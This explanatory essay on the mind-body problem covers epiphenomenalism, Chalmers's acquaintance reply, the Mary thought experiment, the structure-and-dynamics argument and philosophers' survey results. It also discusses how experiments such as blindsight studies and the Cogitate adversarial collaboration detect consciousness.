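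Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, treated the paradox as a problem about coincidence in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). If epiphenomenalism is true, experience has no influence on the physical processes that produce philosophy papers about experience, yet the papers are right. Yudkowsky found it far more plausible that consciousness is among the causes of our talk about it. In a companion essay, he proposed a general rule that if we would not expect a change to affect the internal causes of someone's talk about consciousness, we should not expect it to remove their consciousness. Epiphenomenalists can reply that laws of nature ensure that experiences match reports of them. But then it is a coincidence that the laws produce this match, since they could have paired the same reports with different experiences or with none.

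Carroll makes the argument with two imaginary worlds. P-world consists only of physical stuff. Ψ-world behaves identically, down to each electron, but is fundamentally made of consciousness. Someone in Ψ-world might claim to have private data that favour Ψ-world. But making that claim is behaviour, so its causes have exact counterparts in P-world, where people make the same claim.

We can put this in terms of probability. When we hear a report, the odds we give to Ψ-world over P-world should change according to

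new odds = old odds × (chance of the report in Ψ-world ÷ chance of the report in P-world)

Because the physics is the same in both worlds, a speaker is equally likely to say "I am conscious" in either. Hearing the report therefore does not change the odds that the speaker has extra-physical experiences. This result does not count against interactionists, who think the reports would differ, or physicalists, who think experience is part of the physical process that produces the report.

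### Direct acquaintance

Chalmers replies that people don't learn that they are conscious from their own reports. Having an experience already puts a person in contact with it, a relation he calls *acquaintance*. When someone hears a loud noise, the experience itself is their reason to believe they are hearing it. A zombie makes the same judgment without that reason. To the objection that the zombie would say all the same things, Chalmers answers, "So what?" In the formula, the speaker's evidence is the experience, not the report, and the probability that a zombie has the experience is zero.

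He also has a separate argument that this kind of knowledge does not depend on causes. If I know about chairs only because they affect me, then I could be a brain in a vat, receiving artificial signals that make everything seem the same although there are no chairs. No such story could show that I might be wrong about having experiences at all, because if everything seems the same to me, in the sense of feeling the same, then I am having experiences.

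The philosopher Tim Bayne has questioned whether acquaintance can provide that certainty. According to Chalmers, Bayne notes that acquaintance does not guarantee a correct belief, because a distracted person can misjudge an experience. Chalmers's complaint about causes may then also apply to acquaintance.

Acquaintance also has strangely little effect on what people think. Suppose that at noon someone's experiences of red and green swapped without any physical change, which should be conceivable if zombies are. A rose would now give this person an experience of green, but they would still judge that it looked the same as ever. Chalmers suggests that beliefs about experience, in a fuller sense, may partly consist of the experience, so in that sense the person's belief would have changed. But while most evidence can at least sometimes change what a person says, this change could not lead the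 person to notice anything, or to write a different sentence in a book about acquaintance.

Memory raises a similar problem. Chalmers discusses his memory of the smell of mothballs in a childhood closet. On the view he defends, the experience of the smell may have left no trace. An earlier brain state caused the later one, and he thinks this is enough for a memory, provided that acquaintance justified the original belief. But a person who had been a zombie until this morning would have exactly the same memory. Everyone has to trust their memory, but a physicalist can at least say that the remembered experience helped cause it.

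These difficulties do not refute Chalmers, and acquaintance does answer the charge that nobody could know they were conscious if his view were true. But it doesn't show that his view is true. At most, a person's acquaintance with red shows that the experience exists, which most physicalists accept, and not that it is non-physical. Carroll limits his conclusion to this last point, saying that introspection is not completely unreliable but that people who find zombies conceivable have to admit it gives no evidence that consciousness is non-physical.

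### Hardware, tables and coffee cups

Russellian monists can object that experience does affect behaviour in Ψ-world, since everything there is made of it. Goff put this to Carroll in a podcast debate and afterwards compared consciousness to computer hardware. The same program can run on different machines, but whichever machine runs it carries out the computation.

Carroll answered with the example of two coffee cups, one on a wooden table and the other on an iron table of the same shape. The iron helps hold up its cup, but it explains why cups rest on tables instead of falling no better than wood does, because what matters is that each is a table. Similarly, he said, if a program gives the same result on any suitable machine, the nature of the machine does not explain the result, and consciousness likewise does not explain our behaviour.

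Goff, in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll*, took this as a concession. He argued that his laptop still does something even though Microsoft Word could run on other hardware. If consciousness underlies his behaviour as the laptop underlies Word, he wrote, it has as much of a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

The agreement is narrower than Goff's title suggests. Carroll grants that whatever the world is made of plays a role in what happens, but denies that this role explains why people behave as they do. Goff is right that a cause is still a cause even if something else could have done its job, but this does not answer the argument from reports. A program could print "I am running on silicon" without checking. On a silicon machine, the sentence would be true and silicon would do the printing, but the program would print the same sentence on a machine made of something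 else, so the sentence is no evidence of silicon. Chalmers conceded a similar point in 1996, writing that the paradox arises almost as strongly for views on which experience is the inner nature of matter.

### Why burns hurt

In 1879 the psychologist and philosopher William James gave a different argument against epiphenomenalism. Pains mostly go with harms and pleasures with benefits. Burns hurt, for example, and food is pleasant to a hungry animal. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured animals whose feelings suited their needs, and this pattern would be a remarkable coincidence. Kent relies on this argument when he suggests that there may be new physical laws connected with consciousness.

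Epiphenomenalists can say that experience is a by-product of something useful. The philosopher Frank Jackson compared it to the weight of a polar bear's coat, which evolution did not favour but which comes with the coat's warmth. This may explain why experience exists at all, but not why it fits its causes so well, as pain fits tissue damage. We understand why thick fur is heavy, whereas the epiphenomenalist needs a law that pairs tissue damage with pain, and nothing seems to prevent a law that pairs it with delight.

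Physicalists have an easier answer, because if pain is the brain process that makes an animal withdraw from harm, then natural selection favoured pain when it favoured that process. Type-B materialists still need to explain why the process feels bad, since they agree that nobody could deduce the feeling from the physical facts.

Giving experience a physical effect does not by itself explain why pain tends to accompany harm and pleasure tends to accompany benefit. Suppose the laws connecting mind and matter made pain push animals towards things and pleasure push them away. Evolution would then have produced animals that behaved just as real ones do but felt pleasure when they were burned, and fled because of it. To explain the fit between feeling and survival, a theory must give pain effects and also give a reason why those effects include avoidance. Kent accepts James's argument but admits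 that he is still struggling even to sketch a model that does both.

### Is causation what matters?

Unstable Ontology's 2026 essay *Mental causation is not load-bearing* reaches a similar conclusion about reports. It begins with three questions for epiphenomenalists: why evolution produced consciousness, why our reports match our experiences, and why particular brain states go with particular experiences. The essay argues that *intelligible supervenience* matters more here than the obvious remedy of letting experience cause things. Intelligible supervenience means that the physical facts fix the mental facts in a way that people could come to understand, with no unexplained laws joining the two.

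Its example is a child playing the video game Minecraft, who believes that a monster called a creeper has blown up a building. A strict physicalist might say that only the particles in the computer cause anything. The child's beliefs about creepers are still reliable, and we can see why, because someone who understood the machine could work out from its electrical state where each creeper was.

In the essay's opposite case, a ghost visualises a vast number of coloured shapes, whose changes have exactly the structure of our physics. Here experience causes everything that happens. But the ghost could have visualised some people entirely in grey without altering the structure, and those people would still report seeing colours, so reports would be no guide to experience despite its causal power.

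This is a good argument against relying on Russellian monism to make our reports trustworthy, but it does not show that causation never helps. If an experience of red pushed ions that would otherwise have stayed put, removing the experience would change what the person said. The report would then be evidence of the experience even if nobody understood how the pushing worked, just as people could use thermometers before they understood heat. Reports need to depend on experience in some way. Interactionists can secure this dependence by changing physics, and physicalists can do so by making experience part of the physical process. Someone who does neither has to rely on an unexplained law, and no report could show whether that law holds.

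The essay also does not establish that experience supervenes on physics in a way we can understand. Everyone can agree on what there is to explain about a creeper, such as its position and when it explodes. But people dispute whether anything about red remains to be explained once we have explained such functions. The essay acknowledges this worry and suggests that it may be better to explain why people believe in qualities like red than to find a place for them in physics.

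### The meta-problem and illusionism

Chalmers's *meta-problem* is to explain why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. Strictly speaking, it is one of the easy problems, because saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, and brain mechanisms presumably explain it. The intuitions to be explained include the thoughts that another person might see green where I see red and that a physical duplicate of me might lack experience.

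Chalmers sketched part of an answer in *The Conscious Mind*. Imagine a machine that sees a red tricycle. Asked how it knows the tricycle is there, it would probably say that it just sees it, not that sensors 78 to 84 are active, because it would have no use for such detailed access to its own workings. If it could reflect on this, it might wonder why red looks the way it does. This explains the machine's puzzlement whether or not the machine is conscious.

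Illusionists expect a full explanation of this kind to remove the hard problem. They argue that if we can explain why people believe in felt qualities without mentioning any, we have no reason to think such qualities exist. Chalmers compares this to explaining belief in gods through people's insecurities and their need for a common emotional outlet, which would weaken one reason for believing in gods. He considers the illusionists' argument the most powerful one for a reductive or eliminative view, and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But he thinks the comparison fails because people propose gods to explain other things, whereas experience itself needs explaining.

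*The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* argues that the most defensible version of the illusionist's argument counts only against the justification of our beliefs about experience, not against experience itself. That seems right. A stopped clock gives no reason to believe it is noon, but it may still be noon. To conclude that felt qualities do not exist, illusionists also need to argue that we should not believe in things we have no reason to accept. Chalmers would answer that acquaintance gives us a reason, so the two sides still disagree, as they did after the argument from reports.

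A physicalist can also solve the meta-problem without calling experience an illusion. In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Papineau agrees that explaining these intuitions is important, but thinks that ordinary physicalism, which relies on evidence as well as reasoning, handles them naturally. If an experience of red is a brain process, then an explanation of "I see red" in terms of that process includes the experience.

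Psychologists can study intuitions about zombies even if philosophers disagree about them. In 2018 Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable. Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma have since proposed that the word "zombie" biases people towards imagining a creature with no experience. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers (2022) is sceptical. Philosophers had for years made the same kind of argument using labels such as "imitation man" and "absent qualia", and it did not seem noticeably less effective.

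## Scientific and philosophical claims about consciousness

The claim that the word "zombie" biases people's intuitions is scientific, because psychologists can test it against a rival claim that predicts different answers to a questionnaire. They cannot test whether zombies are possible, because people who think they are expect to observe exactly the same things as people who think they are not. That disagreement is philosophical, and the two sides have to argue about whether the idea is coherent, or about which overall theory is simpler or explains more.

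Whether a claim is scientific or philosophical can depend on which rival it is compared with. "Pain is a brain process" conflicts with the interactionist theory that a non-physical pain pushes ions off their predicted paths, and researchers could in principle settle that dispute by tracking the ions. The claim also conflicts with epiphenomenalism, but epiphenomenalists and physicalists predict the same path for each ion, so tracking ions could not settle this one. The table therefore pairs each claim with a rival.

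| Claim | Rival | What would help to decide | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter in brains obeys the known laws of electromagnetism | A mental influence also moves ions | Measurements of ions in living brains | Scientific |
| A certain brain area is needed for conscious vision | People can see consciously without it | What people with damage to that area report | Scientific, given a rule for inferring experience from reports |
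| Brains have strongly emergent powers | The Core Theory fixes what brains do, or the odds | Particles turning up where the Core Theory did not predict | Scientific |
| Charge is a form of experience | Charge involves no experience | Simplicity and explanatory power | Philosophical |
| Zombies are possible | Any physical duplicate of a person must be conscious | Whether the idea hides a contradiction, and whether conceivable things are always possible | Philosophical |

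### Emergence on both sides of the line

Strong emergence in the behavioural sense, where a brain's particles depart from their predicted paths, counts here as a scientific claim. Goff agrees that it would show up in data. In *Putting Consciousness First* he imagines researchers finding irreducible functions at the front of the brain but not at the back, and says this would be powerful evidence that consciousness is at the front. That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the measurements would reveal new powers without showing that they had anything to do with experience.

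The reasons for expecting such powers are mostly philosophical. Kent writes that James's argument about pain and survival, the arguments for panpsychism and the arguments for dualism all suggest new dynamical laws. None of these arguments starts from an anomalous experimental result, but a hypothesis can be testable whatever its source. For example, Galileo used a thought experiment to argue against the view that heavier objects fall faster, and people could also test that view by dropping two stones of different weights.

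"Consciousness is weakly emergent" combines a scientific claim with a philosophical one. The scientific claim is that a brain's behaviour follows from the laws governing its particles. The philosophical claim, which is disputed, is that experience also follows from those laws, with nothing left to explain, as the temperature of a gas follows from the motion of its molecules. If experimenters tracked every ion in a brain for years and found no deviation from the laws, they would confirm the scientific claim but not the philosophical one, because an epiphenomenalist, who thinks experience has no physical effects, would predict the same result.

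The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael thinks physicists can set aside the philosophical claim. In *Why physics should care about the mind*, Ismael (2022) argues that if consciousness affects how matter moves, physicists can detect it through those effects and will treat it as physical. If it has no such effects, she argues, it is irrelevant to physics. This is sensible advice for physicists, but consciousness could still exist even if it were irrelevant to physics.

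### The structure-and-dynamics argument

Chalmers has an argument that no amount of physics would be enough to settle the matter:

1. Physicists describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. Anything that people can deduce from such a description is also about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody could deduce the truths about experience from the truths of physics.

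"Structure" covers how things are arranged in space and time and the mathematical form of their states. A particle's charge, for example, enters the equations as a number that helps determine how the particle responds to a field. "Dynamics" covers how all this changes. The second premise allows for surprising deductions. Someone who knew the position and motion of every molecule in the air over the Atlantic could in principle work out that a hurricane, which is itself an arrangement of moving air, was forming and which way it would go.

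To support the third premise, Goff points out that scientists can describe a colour's place among other colours by its hue, lightness and saturation. They can say that red is more like orange than like green. He thinks this information, however complete, does not fully convey the redness of red.

The conclusion is about what people can deduce, so it does not establish that experience is non-physical. Chalmers needs a further premise to show that, and many physicalists reject it. But if the argument succeeds as far as its fourth line, physics alone cannot settle every question about consciousness, whether or not physicalism is true.

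### Mary

The standard test case is the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like, so her physical knowledge seems to have left something out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* gives papers from 1982 and 1986 as the classic statements of the case.

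The idea predates the Mary thought experiment. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knew the structure of ammonia but could not work out its smell. The Norwegian sensory biologist Knut Nordby, who studied vision and could not see colours, was a partial real-life Mary.

The knowledge argument requires that Mary, despite perfect reasoning, lack *knowledge* and not just the experience of seeing red, which reading obviously can't produce. Alter (2017), in *Knowledge argument*, sorts the reactions into three groups: some philosophers deny that she learns anything, some accept that she does but deny that this refutes physicalism, and others accept the argument. Jackson himself later retracted it.

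#### Does she learn a fact?

According to the ability reply, which the philosopher David Lewis defended, Mary gains skills but no new facts. She can now recognise red at sight, remember it and imagine it. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles may still be unable to ride one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* also lists the reply that she gains acquaintance with red, perhaps as a traveller who has read every guidebook to a city gets to know it by visiting.

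The trouble with the ability reply is that a person can know what an experience is like without having the skills the reply describes. Someone looking at one of fifty reds on a paint chart knows what that shade looks like, but a minute later may be unable to imagine it or pick it out. Mary also seems able to form new beliefs that, unlike skills, can be true or false, such as the belief that her mother's experience of roses is like the one she is having now.

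#### Old facts in a new form

Many physicalists accept that Mary gains knowledge but think it concerns a fact she already knew. Someone may know that a film starts at eight without realising that it starts *now*. Looking at a clock gives them new knowledge, which may make them hurry, but it is knowledge about the same event. Similarly, Mary may already have known all about a certain brain process and now be thinking about it through the experience itself.

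This reply usually relies on identities discovered by observation, such as water being H₂O. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails, even without any appeal to zombies. If Mary had complete physical knowledge of the world, she could work out which substance fills the lakes, freezes in winter and quenches thirst, and so deduce that water is H₂O, but she could not deduce that a certain brain process is the experience of red. Physicalists who identify the two therefore have to accept the identity as basic. Chalmers says the only basic principles of that kind in other areas are fundamental laws, and he compares calling this one an identity to theft instead of honest toil.

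Physicalists can answer that identities differ from laws because identities need no explanation, a general point that Papineau makes. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens does not go on to ask why Twain was always where Clemens was. But an identity claim still needs evidence, and the evidence that mental states are identical to physical states is a correlation that dualists also accept.

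Supporters of the *phenomenal concept strategy* try to explain why this identity would seem so different from others even if it were true. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, class the "old fact" reply as one version of this strategy. Supporters generally propose that people think about their experiences using special concepts, which are typically acquired by having those experiences and have no logical connection to the concepts of physics. Mary then couldn't deduce what red is like, even if the experience were entirely physical.

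The comparison with the film doesn't provide that explanation by itself. Chalmers notes that telling Mary exactly where she was and what time it was would bring her no closer to knowing what red looks like. DeBrota and List point to a more radical possibility, that some facts hold only from a first-person point of view. List's "I am seeing a beige computer screen right now" holds only from his own point of view, whereas "Christian is seeing a beige computer screen" also holds from other people's. Some philosophers think the first-person sentence states a real fact that no impersonal description of the world includes. If so, dualists and panpsychists who add experiences to such a description would also leave that fact out.

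The phenomenal concept strategy may well defend physicalism against the Mary argument, but it does so by conceding the fourth line of Chalmers's argument. If Mary cannot deduce from physics what seeing red is like, then physics alone does not settle the question. A physicalist who uses this strategy therefore needs a principle from outside physics that links brain processes to experiences.

#### Denying the third premise

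Other physicalists deny that Mary would have anything left to learn. Daniel Dennett imagined someone trying to trick Mary by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. She spots the trick at once, because she knows exactly how her brain would respond to blue and to yellow. Dennett argued that people expect Mary to be surprised only because they can't imagine knowing *everything* physical about colour vision. That is a fair warning, but Mary might identify the colour by noticing her own reactions, which would not show that she already knew what blue looks like.

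Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, makes a more cautious objection. The feeling of touching velvet might be something over and above any pattern of relations, or it might consist entirely in relations among simpler things. He thinks this is an open question that introspection can't answer, so nobody is entitled to assume the third premise. Chalmers says that disputes of this kind usually come down to the intuition that there is something to explain beyond what the brain does. He regards that intuition as close to an observation, while Dennett's side regards it as a habit of thought that more knowledge would remove.

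#### What counts as structure

Some objections are about wording. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, denies that all physical truths are purely structural. Stoljar shows that the argument depends heavily on how "structural" is defined. If structural truths are truths about relations, the second premise is false, because the shape of a region is not a relation but can be deduced from the distances between its points.

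Chalmers later defined structural truths as those expressible using only the vocabulary of space, time, laws, mathematics and logic. But he also defined spatial words by the spatial experiences that things normally cause, so "something causes spatial experiences" counts as a structural truth, and it implies that someone has experiences. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, argues that a small change to the premise about consciousness avoids this result. Alter and Pereboom try to argue without assuming that physics describes only structure and dynamics.

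These objections show that the argument is hard to state exactly. They don't help Mary work out what red looks like from her books.

### Which physics?

Chalmers says the argument does not assume a finished physics, so it also applies to the future physics that physicalists might hope will close the gap. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics, and he expects their successors to do the same, unless physicists one day add consciousness itself to their equations.

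That exception raises Hempel's dilemma again, on which physicalism is false if "physical" refers to today's physics and empty if it refers to the final physics. Ismael's point about detectability illustrates the second problem. If souls moved ions according to an exact law, physicists would presumably add that law to their theory, and "everything is physical" would still count as true even though souls exist.

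Carroll claims only a limited completeness for the Core Theory, which allows a position between the two. We can define "physical" as "described by the Core Theory" and apply physicalism only to everyday things such as brains. Dark matter and the first moments of the universe are then not a problem for the view, since nothing in a brain depends on them. The view still has content, because it would be false if a soul moved even one sodium ion off the path the Core Theory predicts.

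The Core Theory gives the word "physical" a definite meaning inside a head. This works well for the part of physicalism that concerns motion, but does much less for the claim that the physical facts fix experience. The evidence that the theory is complete for brains comes from colliders, torsion balances and chemistry, and all of it concerns what matter does. These experiments would have given the same results if matter had a further property that changed no prediction, so the theory's success does not show that experience is physical in the theory's sense. Russellian monists believe in roughly this sort of property. Stoljar describes another view, which he calls Nagelian monism after Thomas Nagel, that experience depends on physical properties that only an ideal physics would describe.

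### Choosing between theories that predict the same

In *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, Goff (2023) argues that it would settle little if researchers discovered that human consciousness always occurs where integrated information is at its maximum. A physicalist would say that consciousness *is* maximal integrated information. A panpsychist would say that conscious particles combine when integrated information reaches a maximum, and a dualist would say that a law of nature produces consciousness there.

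The discovery would not be strong evidence for any of the three, because none of them predicted which measure would turn out to matter. The odds between them would stay the same, so the choice between them would depend on what the starting odds should be.

#### The case for physicalism

Stoljar calls physicalism elegant because it accounts for the whole world with a small set of basic properties and laws. He says dualism describes the same world with consciousness added on. Physicalists can also point out that people once wrongly doubted that heredity or growth could be physical, and that people who doubt the same about experience may be wrong too.

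Chalmers replies that the vitalists, who thought life needed something beyond ordinary physical processes, doubted that such processes could perform functions such as growth and reproduction. Biologists answered them by showing how physical processes do it. But someone can doubt that experience is physical without doubting that brains can perform their functions. Past successes of physical explanation are mostly explanations of functions, so they support physicalism about experience less than they first appear to. They still give it some support, because past failures of imagination are a reason to distrust "I can't see how this could be physical".

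Seth told Scientific American that physicalism has more "empirical grip" than its rivals and is "doing just fine". He complains that calling consciousness fundamental does not explain why blue looks the way it does, or why people lose consciousness under anaesthesia. Goff said at the 2023 debate that physicalism had led "precisely nowhere". Seth is judging physicalism by research on how experiences vary with brain activity, which has clearly advanced. Goff accepts that research, but he is asking whether physicalism has explained why there is any experience at all. Physicalists can fairly say that their view encourages people to look for more than correlations, but a dualist could run the same experiments and use the results.

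#### Goff's case for panpsychism

Goff accepts that simplicity counts against dualism, which posits two basic kinds of thing, mind and matter. He argues that panpsychism is as simple as physicalism, because physicalists posit only matter and panpsychists explain matter in terms of consciousness. He prefers panpsychism because he thinks the Mary and zombie thought experiments show that physicalism is incoherent, while simple conscious things interacting in the right way would have exactly the structure that physicists describe.

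He acknowledges that the conclusion depends on those arguments. Anyone who thinks the phenomenal concept strategy works, for example, has no reason to break the tie in panpsychism's favour.

Counting a theory's basic kinds of thing also leaves out part of its complexity. Goff's own 2024 theory needs one law for where new subjects appear and another for which experiences they take over, and a dualist's laws linking brains to experiences may be no more complicated. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) asks how anyone would state, test or confirm such laws, and calls the programme a promissory note. Similarly, physicalists who treat the link between brain and experience as a basic identity need fewer basic kinds of thing, but they also need a long list of identities that nobody can deduce.

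Other views also have one basic ingredient. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, agree with Goff that data alone cannot settle which of these theories is right, and that they must be judged on coherence and simplicity. They use those standards to defend a form of idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally experiential and that matter is how it appears from outside. In their comparison, physicalism, panpsychism and idealism are equally economical, and each has a large unsolved problem. Physicalists have to explain how mind comes from matter, panpsychists how small minds combine, and idealists how one field of experience divides into many subjects. Other things being equal, simplicity is a decent reason to prefer any of the three to dualism, but not a reason to prefer one of them to the others.

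### How sharp is the line?

The philosopher W. V. Quine would have doubted the distinction between scientific and philosophical claims. He argued that people test many beliefs at once, and that no sharp boundary separates claims that are true because of what words mean from claims that depend on how the world is. For example, it long seemed part of the idea of time that two events either happen at the same moment or do not. Einstein gave up that idea for events in different places, partly in response to what physicists had learned about light.

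If concepts can change like this, future neuroscience might change what people find conceivable about consciousness. Rovelli made a similar argument in his reply to Goff's book. Goff answers that the concept of experience is a special case, because people are more certain that they have experiences than they are of any scientific result. But Mary's story and the zombie argument also depend on a judgement about what follows from a complete physical description, and that judgement is much less certain.

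Figdor (2026) argues in *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem* that research on animals is changing the mind-body problem from one about human minds and bodies into one about how to classify many types of mind in a way tied to their evolutionary history.

Goff also accepts that the division of labour between science and philosophy is open to dispute. He compares it to ethics, where facts about chickens are relevant to whether it is all right to kill them for food, but few people expect an experiment to settle the question. People who deny that science can answer it are not rejecting science.

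Physicists themselves argue about theories whose testable predictions differ little or not at all. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), 35.7% of 1,675 respondents favoured the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and 11% favoured many-worlds. Much of that disagreement is about simplicity and explanation.

The line between scientific and philosophical claims about consciousness is blurred, and it can move when someone thinks of a new experiment. It is still useful, because if two theories agree about what every particle does, particle physics can't decide between them.

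### What philosophers and physicists think

None of the ten questions in the physicists' survey was about consciousness, so the survey doesn't show how many physicists are physicalists. Individual physicists do disagree, as Carroll and Kent do.

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives figures on philosophers' views from 2020. About 1,000 to 1,700 people answered each question below, and those not included in the figures given chose some other answer.

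| Question | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62%, no 30% |
| Are zombies possible? | Inconceivable 16%, conceivable but impossible 37%, possible 24% |
| What is consciousness? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% |

(Functionalists define conscious states by what they do, and eliminativists deny that consciousness exists.)

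*materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), a post on Goff's blog, notes that panpsychism was not an option in the 2009 survey. It also points out that, oddly, only 2% of respondents said that particles are conscious, far fewer than chose panpsychism. Some who chose panpsychism may think that the universe as a whole is conscious, or that particles have only ingredients of experience.

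People outside philosophy also find consciousness hard to classify. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) compared people's views of consciousness and digestion. People generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

The philosophers' answers about zombies bear most directly on whether physics alone could settle questions about consciousness. About 61% find zombies conceivable, including many who think they are impossible. If these philosophers mean "conceivable" in Chalmers's strict sense, they think nobody could deduce from the physical facts alone that a person is conscious. Since only 32% reject physicalism, many physicalists apparently share this view.

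## What experiments on consciousness can observe

To find out whether conscious vision needs a certain brain area, researchers must be able to tell when someone is having a visual experience. They can record the person's words, behavior and brain activity, but not the experience itself.

The standard experiment keeps the stimulus fixed while the experience varies. A screen briefly shows a square or a diamond, followed by a pattern that makes the shape hard to see. The person presses one button to say which shape it was and another to say whether they saw it. With the right timing, people report seeing the shape on about half the trials. Researchers then compare brain activity on the "seen" and "unseen" trials.

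This comparison relies on what the philosopher Matthias Michel calls a *detection procedure*, a rule for inferring whether someone is conscious of something. Here the rule is that people experienced the shape when they pressed "seen" and did not when they pressed "unseen". Researchers observe the button presses but assume the rule. If some "unseen" trials involved a faint experience, researchers would be comparing strong experiences with weak ones, and might mistake a process that lets people report an experience for the one that produces it.

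### Are experiences like dinosaurs?

In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff argues that consciousness differs from everything else that scientists cannot observe. Physicists never see an isolated quark, but they believe in quarks because quarks explain what detectors record. Goff says consciousness is the thing that needs explaining, and Chalmers makes the same point in reply to illusionists.

Michel disagreed in MindChat's *Matthias Michel* (2021), an episode of the podcast that Goff hosts with Frankish. Nobody can observe a living sauropod, but palaeontologists can explain how sauropods lived from the traces they left. Michel thinks a person's report is likewise a trace of an experience. Goff answered that all the evidence about dinosaurs is public, whereas someone in pain also has private evidence, their awareness of the pain.

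Michel replied that if people can observe their own consciousness from the inside, it should be easier to study than dinosaurs, which nobody can observe at all. He also doubted that private awareness counts as scientific data. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have got the idea for the structure of benzene from a dream, but the dream was not evidence for that structure.

Michel is right that reports can be good evidence of something hidden. But palaeontologists can check how bones relate to muscles in living birds and crocodiles, then apply what they learn to fossils. When the hidden thing is experience, each of us can compare it with a report only in our own case.

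Goff also says that experiments on consciousness can only establish correlations. This slightly understates what they can show, because researchers can intervene. When they stimulate the visual cortex electrically, people report flashes of light. This is good evidence that activity there helps cause the experience, though dualists would expect the same result.

Michel compares detecting consciousness to a problem in the early study of temperature. Researchers needed to know the temperature to test a thermometer, but they had no other reliable way to measure it. They began with sensations of hot and cold, which they knew were unreliable, and gradually found better indicators. Reports could be a similar starting point for detecting consciousness.

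The comparison is encouraging, but people came to trust thermometers partly because readings from different kinds agreed. Michel points out that if people appear to be conscious of 90% of stimuli under one procedure and 80% under another, one procedure may be less accurate, or the two may be measuring different things.

### When people say they saw nothing

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter asks them to guess, they can often point to a light there or say which way it is moving. This ability is called *blindsight*. Many researchers conclude that these patients perceive the light without consciously experiencing it, and that conscious vision normally depends on the damaged area.

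A person who is merely cautious could behave the same way. Michel notes that people become more reluctant to say they saw something when the stimulus is weak. Suppose a flash produces a brain signal that varies from trial to trial, with an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without a flash, the signal averages 0 and varies by the same amount. Someone who says "I saw it" only when the signal exceeds 2 will miss 84% of the flashes. But if the experimenter asks which of two moments contained the flash, the same person can pick the moment with the stronger signal and be right 76% of the time.

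The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have poor conscious vision and are cautious about reporting what they see. Researchers can measure how cautious a patient is, but they cannot determine from this whether a signal too weak to report came with a faint experience.

Very brief displays raise the possibility that people experience more than they can report. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling described experiments in which he showed people up to twelve letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only four or five, though they often said they had seen more. But when a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row of four to report, they could name about three letters from any row. Most of the letters must still have been available somewhere in the brain when the tone sounded.

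The philosopher Ned Block thinks people consciously see more than they can hold in mind and report, a phenomenon called *overflow*. His opponents reply that people consciously see that there are letters, but most of the details stay unconscious until the tone directs attention to them. Both sides expect people to name the same letters. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) conclude that no measurement can establish a kind of consciousness that is separate from a person's access to it.

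Michel rejects overflow but thinks some versions are more plausible than others. People may well feel the weight of their clothes without noticing it, a kind of example that goes back to the eighteenth century. It is harder to believe that someone staring at a screen and waiting for a square experiences the square without noticing it. This is a sensible reason to trust most "unseen" reports in the standard experiment, though it relies on a judgement about plausibility.

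Brain activity on "seen" trials may also reflect deciding what to say and pressing a button, so *no-report experiments* track what people experience without asking them. If each eye sees a different moving pattern, people usually experience first one and then the other. Small involuntary eye movements follow whichever pattern the person is experiencing, so researchers can use them to detect the changes. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige cite evidence that some activity in the front of the brain is linked to reporting an experience rather than having it.

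But researchers know what the eye movements indicate only because they have compared them with reports. No-report experiments separate experience from the act of reporting within a particular trial, but they still rely on reports from other occasions.

### A test of two theories

Researchers' methods can also favour their own theories. Mudrik (2025) cites a study that could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone, whatever the results were. One remedy is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against them. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is funding a series of these. The first, by the Cogitate Consortium, compared two theories:

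- **Global neuronal workspace theory** holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, has a central role, and each broadcast begins with a burst of activity called ignition.
- **Integrated information theory** places consciousness in the network that works most as a single whole, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain.

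Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded brain activity in 120 people with functional MRI and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active nerve cells. The other 34 were epilepsy patients, whose brain activity was recorded with electrodes inside their skulls.

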